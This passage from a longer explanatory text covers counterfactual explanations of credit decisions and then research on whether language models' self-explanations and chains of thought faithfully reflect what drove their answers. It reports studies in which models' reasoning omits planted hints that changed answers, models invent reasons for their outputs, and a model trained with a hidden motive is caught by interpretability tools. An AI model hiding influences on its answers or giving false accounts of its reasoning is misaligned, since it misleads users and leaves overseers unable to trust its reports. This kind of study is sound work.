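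λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. Here x is the applicant's real file, f is the model, y′ is the output she wanted, and d measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The left-hand term is large if the altered file misses the wanted output, and the right-hand term is large if it strays far from the real file. The software raises the number λ step by step and repeats the search until the output is close enough to y′. Engineers train neural networks with the same kind of search, except that in training the weights change and the files stay fixed.

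For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the facts in the file. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ on fact k: it is the median gap between a person's value and the median value. A rise of £5,000 therefore counts as a small change if incomes in the data vary a lot. Adding up plain differences, instead of squaring them first, tends to produce answers that change only one or two facts.

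Such answers suit people without technical training. They are short and contrastive in Miller's sense, explaining why the applicant was refused rather than approved, and they seem to tell the applicant what to do next. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites studies in which people found counterfactuals easier to act on than factor scores, especially after a bad outcome. It also cites evidence that a counterfactual may be worse than a list of scores if it doesn't fit the person's needs. Lenders have reason to like the method too, since it works with any model and lets them keep the model secret.

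### What the applicant will assume

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. The bank refuses her the loan and suggests she raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she will have the money at 34.

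The bank's claim is about a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $14,000. When she reapplies, she will be two years older and better paid, and nobody has run the model on an application with those details. Her plan will work only if the model behaves in ways she cannot check.

She assumes that a higher balance or income can't hurt her application, so if $14,000 is enough, $16,000 should be too. Models with this property are called monotonic, and a forest of decision trees need not be one. Each tree splits the range of balances at points that happened to separate good borrowers from bad ones in the old data, and the forest combines the trees' predictions. If several past borrowers with about $16,000 defaulted, the forest might approve her at $14,000, refuse her at $16,000 and approve her again at $20,000. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas,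 Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have stayed for five or more. It adds that people rarely hit a target exactly, so an applicant who falls short or overshoots may end up worse off than before.

She also assumes that the advice will still apply if other things in her life change, such as her turning 34. The forest could have a cutoff at that age, so that it approves a 33-year-old with $14,000 but requires $18,000 from a 34-year-old. She would then follow the advice exactly and be refused again.

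Finally, she may assume that similar people would get similar advice. If so, anyone in their early thirties with roughly her income and less than $5,000 in the bank could get the loan by saving about $10,000 more. But if the line between approval and refusal is jagged, a colleague with $4,500 might need to save another $25,000. She then couldn't use the colleague's experience to judge her own case, and even a small error in her recorded balance could have changed the bank's advice.

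Günther and colleagues show a case where all of these assumptions fail, using a forest of only twenty trees that they trained to predict incomes in California. They accept that a bank might be unlikely to use such an erratic model, but the applicant can't assume this. They also prove that a counterfactual is uninformative, in the sense of the previous section, if it holds neither for small changes to the suggested file nor for people similar to the applicant. It remains uninformative even if the applicant knows that more is never worse.

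### The choices behind "closest"

The answer also depends on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, and then asked what would have made each prediction average. When distance was the sum of the squared differences, the software mostly changed the earlier grades, because they run on a much narrower scale than the exam scores. When the researchers limited race to its two recorded values, the suggested grade average was −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, both impossible. With the MAD distance, the software kept the earlier grades the same and changed the exam scores.

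For two Black students, the software also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the result depended.

Rescaling removes absurd answers, but it doesn't settle which scale is right. As Barocas and colleagues point out, one lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's data might make it $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice. Neither figure measures how much money, time or effort the change would take, which differs from person to person.

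The choice of distance measure can even determine whether an applicant learns of discrimination. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a fictional 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Each row of the table describes changes that would have got her a loan, and a smaller distance means the changed file is closer to her own.

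| Changes to her file | Facts changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| Income €35,000, male, age 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| Income €30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| Income €30,000, male, permanent job, age 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

A lender that prefers the fewest changes has to tell her that being a man would have helped, while one that uses the distance in the last column can advise her to find a permanent job. Both measures are standard, and a lender could look at the whole list before announcing which one it uses. Hinns and colleagues found that such cherry-picking is hard for an outside auditor to detect, even with full access to the procedure, because explanations vary so much even without it. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of an applicant from an Australian credit dataset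 for whom ten counterfactual algorithms returned widely differing explanations.

Often the software doesn't find the closest file. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, review how long an exact search takes. It is fast for single decision trees, simple linear models and monotonic models. For neural networks and forests of trees it is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Artelt and colleagues prove that, if this doubt is correct, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation for these models. Their proofs concern the worst case and yes-or-no inputs, so the search may be easier for an ordinary credit file. They suggest settling for a reasonably good counterfactual instead of the best one. This is sensible, but "the smallest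 change" in a bank's letter may then be only the smallest one its software found.

### From the file to real life

Software can change one number in a person's file by itself, but the person usually can't do so without affecting other numbers. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender that looks at income and length of employment. It refuses a man and tells him to earn more. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero and the lender may refuse him again. If he stays and waits for a raise, both numbers improve, and he may need a smaller raise than the lender said. He may not know that length of employment counts, since the explanation mentioned only income.

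Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the facts in a file as independent. They defend this by arguing that accurate models of cause and effect are hard to build, and that someone looking for errors in her file doesn't need one. If the bank recorded her income wrongly, correcting it changes only that number. The defence is good for checking a file but much weaker for planning a career, where changing one fact can change others. Wachter and colleagues concede that such side effects may undermine the advice.

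Some changes are impossible, such as becoming three years younger, and developers can set the software to exclude them. But if a refusal depended mainly on age or race, an explanation that mentions only changeable facts might lead the applicant to believe that she could have controlled the result.

The lender doesn't know the applicant's other goals, either. Someone who is about to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay just to improve her chances of getting credit. To tailor its advice, the lender would need to know about her health, her family and her plans, which few people would want to share. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy.

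Even "approval" is ambiguous, because a loan can be approved at different interest rates. An applicant who learns how to qualify for a high-interest loan may learn nothing about how to get a lower rate. The lender decides which loan the explanation is about, and could choose the one that earns it the most. Barocas and colleagues want lenders at least to disclose how they generate their explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty lawyers owe their clients.

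### Explaining a refusal and promising an approval

"With $14,000 you would have got the loan" describes a past decision. It doesn't guarantee that the applicant will get the loan if they save $14,000. Researchers use "recourse" to mean what a person can do to change an unfavourable outcome, and that depends on the future decision.

Lenders routinely retrain their models. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows mathematically that trends over time can make advice fail, even advice designed to be robust, and that forecasts from past data only partly solve the problem. Advice can also fail because people follow it. If many refused applicants raise their balances to $14,000 and the bank retrains its model on data that include them, the balance it requires may change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) analyses this effect.

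If the bank has only a limited amount to lend, a recommendation can fail even when the model stays the same. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) shows that when many people follow their recommendations, the score needed for acceptance can rise and leave some of them below it. Jabbari proposes taking the expected rise into account when choosing who gets a recommendation and what score they should aim for. In his experiments, individual targets could make the advice more reliable, but applicants had to do more to reach them. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) instead proposes guaranteeing recommendations for a set period, so that people have time to act on them before they reapply.

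Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could commit itself, either by continuing to use the old model for the applicant or by agreeing in a contract to grant the loan if she makes the change within a certain time. The lender would then carry the risk that its old model was wrong, which presumably makes the idea unattractive to banks. Without such a commitment, the applicant carries the whole risk, and she may spend two years saving before she finds out whether she now qualifies.

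She may also think the refusal was wrong and want the bank to reverse it. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that she then needs different counterfactuals. Hearing about facts she can change would help her get a better result next time, but to contest the old one she needs to hear about facts that should never have counted, such as race or gender, most of which she can't change. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience, or if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change by the employer's measure, but Kenji should still be able to use the counterfactual about race to demand a review.

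To find every such counterfactual, an employer would have to try changing every combination of the suspect facts. A model might reject someone who would have succeeded as a white man, even though changing only race or only gender would have made no difference. Three yes-or-no facts give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own. The limit matters to companies because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model. The man who asked about ibuprofen can already do something similar by asking the chatbot the same question about another drug. But the chatbot generates its words partly at random, so he would have to ask each version several times before he could attribute a difference in the answers to the drug.

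### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that lenders keep using counterfactuals but attach a card describing when each one applies. Their example uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data. The bank refuses an applicant who has no savings and advises her to open a savings account with at least 100 marks in it. According to the card, the advice still works if she saves more, but only if she doesn't open a current account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference. Other changes, such as a new job or another dependant, might lead to a second refusal. The card also shows that the bank refuses similar applicants for the same reason and gives them the same advice if they are under 26.5 years old, have no current account and have less than 100 marks in savings.

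The condition about the current account shows why a card could help. Few people would guess that opening a current account could stop them from getting a loan, and an ordinary counterfactual would not have included that condition.

To issue a card, the provider must work out two regions. This is easy with a decision tree, because each result comes from a short series of questions with fixed limits. Suppose the 32-year-old's bank uses a tree that approves people who are over 30, earn between $42,000 and $60,000 and have a balance above $13,500, and refuses people who meet the first two conditions but have a lower balance. The software first finds a counterfactual, here a balance of $14,000, and then reads off the limits on the path that leads to it. Those limits define the region in which the approval holds. At 34, with an income of $55,000 and a balance of $14,000, she would be inside it.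 With an income of $61,000, she would be outside it, and the card would not guarantee approval.

The other region contains the people whom the bank refuses now but would approve after the same change. To find it, the software shifts the approval region back by $10,000, which lowers the minimum balance to $3,500, and keeps only the applicants the tree currently refuses. The card can then say that the same advice works for anyone over 30 with the right income and a balance between $3,500 and $13,500. The software produces the text by inserting the numbers into template sentences.

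Günther and colleagues don't claim that a card can make sense of every explanation. If the region is tiny, the card will show that the advice is fragile, which is useful to know but doesn't help anyone get a loan. Each kind of explanation and each use needs its own design, and the researchers leave it to future studies to test whether people understand the cards.

The method has two further limits. The regions describe the model as it is today, so a card offers no protection if the model is retrained. The method also computes regions only for single decision trees, where a bank could simply show the applicant the few questions that led to her refusal. Applicants need the cards most when the model is a forest or a neural network, but there the provider would have to find another way to work out how the model treats files similar to the applicant's.

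### Ranges instead of single points

Counterfactuals can also give people ranges instead of exact values, for example that a balance anywhere from $14,000 to $19,000 would have been enough. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested these interval counterfactuals on 236 people recruited online. They cite a count that found only 7% of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactuals test it on users.

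The participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from a model that used ten facts about each house. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received no explanations, and the other three received SHAP scores, ordinary counterfactuals and interval counterfactuals, respectively. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model to price it 50,000 lower.

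Everyone first saw the model's price and any explanation for 20 houses, and guessed each house's true price. For the next 20 houses, they saw neither and guessed both the true price and the model's price. For the last 30, they chose whether to rely on the model or their own estimate, and better results improved their chance of winning a gift card.

In the opening round, people with interval counterfactuals guessed significantly closer to the true price than people with no explanation, but the SHAP and ordinary counterfactual groups did not. In the next round, no group was significantly better than the others at predicting the model's output. In the last round, the interval group relied on the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared for houses where the researchers hid three of the ten facts.

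Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so their results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior. Ordinary counterfactuals narrowly missed significance when compared with no explanation (p = 0.079), so the two kinds of counterfactual may differ very little. The extra reliance is also hard to interpret because the researchers never varied the model's accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether people trusted it at the right times. The participants were pricing other people's houses and didn't have to act on a counterfactual, which is a much easier position than having to save $10,000 on a bank's advice.

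## Language models explaining their own answers

A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. For example, when the man with back pain asks the chatbot how it arrived at its warning about ibuprofen, he reads that lisinopril relaxes his blood vessels, that ibuprofen makes the body hold on to salt and water, and that the chatbot weighed these effects before advising against regular use. The explanation is in plain language, and he can ask follow-up questions about it, which he can't do with a list of factor scores.

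The chatbot's software adds his question to the end of the conversation and generates this reply token by token, as it did the warning. It doesn't look up a record of how the warning was produced. The model can use some traces of the earlier calculation, because each new token can draw on the lists of numbers computed for earlier parts of the conversation. But it can write a good reply without them. Its training text presumably contains many passages in which people explain why certain drugs don't mix, and a reply based on those would look the same to him. The pharmacology may be correct either way, but he can't tell whether "weighed these effects" describes anything the computer did.

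### What a model wrote about its own arithmetic

In a few simple cases, researchers have been able to compare such an account with the calculation itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one involving the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. The model answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

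The researchers had traced which patterns in the model's internal numbers contributed to the answer, and they found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other computed only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9. Together, these results give 95. The researchers saw no sign of the schoolbook method.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of adding during training, so the two need not match. The schoolbook method is still a valid way to check that the answer is 95, so the model's explanation justified the answer but didn't describe how the model produced it. Tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and understanding what it captures takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

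People also give wrong accounts of their own choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right, and nobody gave its position as the reason. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) summarises the psychologists' view as saying that people can notice that something unusual has happened in their minds, but invent an account of what it was. The shoppers weren't lying, and a chatbot can also explain itself wrongly without intending to deceive.

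### Reasoning written before the answer

An explanation that a language model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model writes it first, but the model might have given the same answer without it.

Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's written explanations only sometimes matched its internal computation. When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the internal ones, which included taking the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the prompt suggested an answer to a hard problem, the model sometimes worked backwards from that answer to produce steps that would lead to it.

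Someone who only reads the text can't tell these cases apart, so most researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning didn't mention the cause. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

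*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts this history and extends the test to twelve models that anyone can download. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. Young then picked one wrong option per question at random and asked again with a hint pointing to it. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted its answer as influenced by the hint. Another language model then read the reasoning and judged whether it openly relied on the hint.

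The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning disclosed them in 69.7% of these. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not clearly higher for bigger models. It also depended on the kind of hint.

| What the prompt claimed | Share of influenced cases in which the reasoning disclosed it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
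| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The hints at the top of the table most resemble what ordinary users write. People are much more likely to tell a chatbot that their doctor thinks a drug is fine than to give it a stolen answer key.

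The rates depend heavily on who or what judges the reasoning. Young also used a combination of keyword rules and three other judges, which put disclosure at 82.6% for the same cases. For DeepSeek-R1 he measured a disclosure rate of 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found, and he suggests that his blunter hints, his looser criterion and possible updates to the model account for the difference. So no single percentage describes how often chains of thought disclose the hints a model used. The length of the reasoning isn't a reliable guide either, because Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that omitted a hint the model had used tended to be longer, while Young found no consistent relationship.

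A simple keyword search found a larger gap between the reasoning and the final answer. The hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final answer in only about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. The evidence does not establish Young's conclusion that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it, because the keyword search also counted reasoning that mentioned the professor only to disagree, and the prompt asked the models to select an option, not to explain their choice. But a user who reads only the final answer, perhaps because the company hides the reasoning, will see far less of what influenced it.

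*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) shows when written reasoning is more reliable. All eleven models followed simple hints, which they could use at once, often without saying so. When the hints were complex, so that a model had to compute something to use them, most models followed a hint without disclosing it about as rarely as they would pick the hinted option by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it nearly always disclosed them. This is probably because a model that needs to write down its steps can't easily leave them out. The result is reassuring for long calculations, but less so for the ibuprofen question, which a model can probably answer without writing any reasoning.

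*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found unfaithful reasoning even without artificial, planted hints. A model may answer "yes" both when asked if X is greater than Y and when asked if Y is greater than X, so at least one of the two chains of thought must support a false answer. The paper also gives examples of chains of thought that omit important parts of the model's decision, but these don't show how common the problem is.

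### Predicting the model's next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to hint tests, which is that they will have less and less to measure as models get better at ignoring hints. The paper proposes judging explanations by their usefulness. If an explanation reveals the criteria behind an answer, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answers in similar cases.

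In the main experiment, a model might read that a man in his forties has chest pain but normal cholesterol and blood pressure, decide whether he has heart disease, and explain its answer. The researchers then pick another patient from the same medical data who differs from him in at most two respects. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first patient, the first model's answer and the new patient. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Researchers call the ability to predict a model's answers simulatability.

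Predictors are often right even without an explanation, which leaves less room for improvement. The researchers therefore calculate how much of the available room the explanation fills, and call the result the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation, and A₁ is the share with it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.275, or about 35%. With explanations, mistakes fell from 275 to about 180 per 1,000 predictions. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

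Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered three medical problems, incomes, employees who might quit, a bank's marketing campaign and moral dilemmas. They averaged the results across five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11% to 37%. Among the smaller open models, the gain tended to grow with size, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

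These gains could arise even if a model had no special knowledge of itself, since any sensible reason for an answer might help a predictor. The researchers checked this by swapping each explanation for one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how briefly she had worked there, while Claude listed her low salary, junior position, age and education. The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors correctly predicted its answer from GPT-5.2's explanation, but none did from Claude's.

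Across the five model families, a model's own explanations beat the outsiders' by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This small but consistent difference suggests that self-explanations contain some information that an outsider can't get from the question and the answer. But for the GPT-5 family, the predictors' gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the outsiders', so explanations written without access to the model provided nearly nine tenths of the benefit. The outsiders' explanations could still be accurate, because models trained on similar text may well use similar criteria.

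The average also doesn't show how often explanations fail. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong despite having the explanation. The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading", though some of the predictors might have been wrong without them too. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so the two answers are consistent with a choice based on sex but not with the stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

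Moral dilemmas produced the weakest results, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so the predictors would have done better without its explanations. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, which are plainly relevant to income, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This suggests that the models were not mostly hiding their use of sensitive facts. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble putting complicated criteria into words.

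The models also rated their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. High-confidence answers came with more helpful explanations but were correct 57% of the time, compared with 68% for the few low-confidence answers. The man could therefore get a wrong answer even when the model reported high confidence and its explanation was fairly faithful.

### Human readers instead of predictors

All the predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer of a "robot" (GPT-4), and a follow-up question, then guessed how the robot would answer the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation.

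After participants saw an explanation, the accuracy of their guesses rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The study had no group that guessed twice without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from making a second attempt. Even so, participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot.

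The participants also wrote down how they had reached their guesses. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes they misled participants who had been right at first, through a convincing detail that had no bearing on the robot's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from this that the robot would call police work dangerous.

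Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models, which benefited much more from the explanations than the people did. The models benefited about equally from chains of thought and from explanations given after the answer. On the questions that people had also judged, the models made the same guess as the people only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so it is risky to assume that the gains Mayne and colleagues measured would carry over to human readers. However, the two studies differ in other ways. Hong and Roth used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and asked it general knowledge questions, not questions about patients or employees.

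### Letting the model name the change

A model can also explain itself with a counterfactual. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, among other tasks. They then asked each model to change the review as little as possible so that its own verdict would flip, gave it the edited review, and checked whether the verdict flipped. This test is convenient because it doesn't require seeing inside the model.

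Larger models did much better. The share of verdicts that flipped rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Better self-knowledge may not explain the whole increase, though. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" would change almost any reader's verdict, so a model may succeed just by understanding film reviews.

The wording of the request also mattered. In one version, the researchers asked the model to name the key evidence for its verdict before editing the review. Its edits became smaller and closer to the passages that human readers had marked as important, but they flipped the verdict less reliably. The request made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. The man could affect a chatbot's explanation in the same way without noticing, for instance by asking for the three main reasons for its advice when there may not have been three.

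### Why the findings can differ

Models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers, yet they help to predict those models' answers. Both findings can be true because the two kinds of study test different things. Suppose the man had written "my pharmacist says it's fine", and the chatbot had replied that an occasional tablet is acceptable because short use rarely harms the kidneys. If the remark about the pharmacist changed the answer, the explanation fails a hint test because it doesn't mention the remark. It may still help someone predict that the chatbot would warn another patient against taking ibuprofen every day for months, so it could do well in the test by Mayne and colleagues.

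The percentages also describe different sets of cases. Hint studies count only those in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25% of such hints, but most questions contain no planted hint, so this doesn't mean that 75% of its explanations were false. Mayne and colleagues average over ordinary cases and report how much predictions improved. A 35% gain doesn't mean that 35% of the explanations were true. Neither figure gives the man the probability that the explanation he received is faithful, and neither shows whether ibuprofen is safe for him, which is what he most wants to know.

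Developers can at least use such tests to train models. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and rewarded a model for mentioning an inserted word if, and only if, the word had changed the answer. In one example, the model has to say why Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

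After training, the correlation between the words that affected the answers and the words that the explanations mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. The improvement carried over to new kinds of questions, but it carried over poorly from inserted words to remarks expressing the user's opinion, and not at all for one of the two models. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models only to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this but still didn't mention the insertions when explaining their answers. So a model may be able to identify an influence when asked about it directly and still leave it out of its explanation.

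### Reading the numbers inside

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) also tested for a more direct link between a model's internal numbers and what it writes about itself. Lindsey recorded the pattern of numbers that a word such as "bread" produces inside a Claude model, added that pattern to the model's calculation during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported one.

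The models may have invented the rest of what they wrote. They sometimes added that the thought felt too intense or stood out unnaturally, which the experiment could not confirm. Later work casts doubt even on their ability to name the word. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* repeated the experiment with two large open models and found that they could detect that something was off without identifying what it was. Their most common wrong guess was "apple", whatever the injected word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports evidence that detecting an injection and naming it rely on separate mechanisms. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in open models too, but the result depended on the prompt. One model's accuracy fell from 75% to 38% when the prompt included a document about introspection.

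In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model replied that it was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's calculations before the answer, it tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. Its reply therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which contradicts the view that models have no access to what produced their answers. The reason it gave was still false, since the word had come from the researcher.

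Other researchers translate the model's internal numbers into text instead of relying on the model's own account. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a model. The researchers leave one copy unchanged and take the numbers they want to understand from it. They train a second copy to describe these numbers in words, and a third to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The score improves as the reconstructed numbers get closer to the originals. The descriptions are useless at first, but become more informative as the second and third copies improve.

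The score measures whether the description carries enough information to rebuild the numbers, so a description that gets the subject right but invents a detail may still score well. One description, for example, included a false claim that the conversation contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone with the conversation can catch that mistake, but an invented statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and tries to confirm those themes by other means.

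Even so, the method can reveal things that the model's own text omits. The company trained a model to have a hidden motive and then set an automated investigator to find it. The investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method and in less than 3% without it. But each set of numbers takes hundreds of tokens to describe, and a model computes a new set for every token it reads or writes, so describing a whole conversation would take a lot of computation. Anthropic has published a demonstration for several open models that anyone can try, but it doesn't offer the man a readout of the conversation he has just had.

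### What the chatbot user can do with the reply

He can treat the chatbot's reply about ibuprofen as an argument, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) recommend in *From Plausible to Actionable* for people who use language models to make decisions. The reply contains claims about the human body and a claim about what the chatbot did. He can ask a pharmacist whether ibuprofen makes the body hold on to salt and water, or ask the chatbot for a source. He can't check the claim that the chatbot weighed the two effects, but he doesn't need it.

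A model's explanation of its own answer works only if the reader checks it. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a reader without medical training may be convinced by an explanation's technical terms when a doctor would see that the reasoning is flawed. They also cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

If he wants to know what influenced the answer, he can vary his wording, just as he could vary the drug. Suppose he mentioned that his pharmacist had approved the ibuprofen. He can ask several times with that sentence and several times without it, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. If the chatbot usually warns him when he leaves the sentence out and usually doesn't when he includes it, the remark made a difference, whatever the self-explanation said. He won't learn from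 this why the remark mattered or which answer is right.

The woman who was refused a loan may also receive an explanation written by a language model. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using language models to turn technical explanations, such as factor scores, into plain language for non-experts. They warn that the text may leave things out or add causes that weren't in the original, and want an automatic check before anyone reads it. Even a perfect translation would keep the faults of the scores, so she still wouldn't know whether saving more would get her the loan, and she can't experiment on the bank's model to find out.

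## Source citations: what they show and how often they hold

The man who asked about ibuprofen can also ask the chatbot for its sources. A citation links a statement to a document that is supposed to support it. Unlike a self-explanation, it leads to something outside the model that he can read himself. Some chatbots cite sources unprompted and others only on request. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine chatbots with surgical questions. Four gave no references at first, but all nine did when asked.

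### How an answer gets its links

Most chatbots that cite web pages use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the model's input. The process starts with a search, often guided by developer instructions that the user doesn't see. The sample instructions in *CITECHOICE* (2026) require the model to search before it answers, use only the sources the search returns, and mark factual claims with a source's identifier. For the man's question, the model might search for "lisinopril ibuprofen interaction".

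The software then cuts the documents into passages and keeps a few of them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions from Wikipedia. It found the 30 passages that best matched the words of the question, ranked them again with a second model and passed only the top five to the language model.

The language model writes its answer from the question and the passages, and it generates the citation markers as part of the same text. The software then turns each marker into a link. Nothing in this procedure ensures that a sentence citing passage 2 came from passage 2.

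Some systems add citations after the model has written its answer, using a separate search for documents that match it. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, since the search plays no part in writing the answer.

"Deep research" tools, which search many times and write a long report, put more steps between a cited page and the sentence that cites it. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, the program that writes the report works from a plan, one-page notes by other programs and a numbered list of links. If a note contains a mistake about a page, the report can repeat the mistake and still link to that page.

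Chatbots sometimes cite no sources. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. About 9% of all answers, and about 11% of answers to health questions, had no citations. The models presumably wrote the answers without citations from what they had learned in training.

### What supports an answer and what produced it

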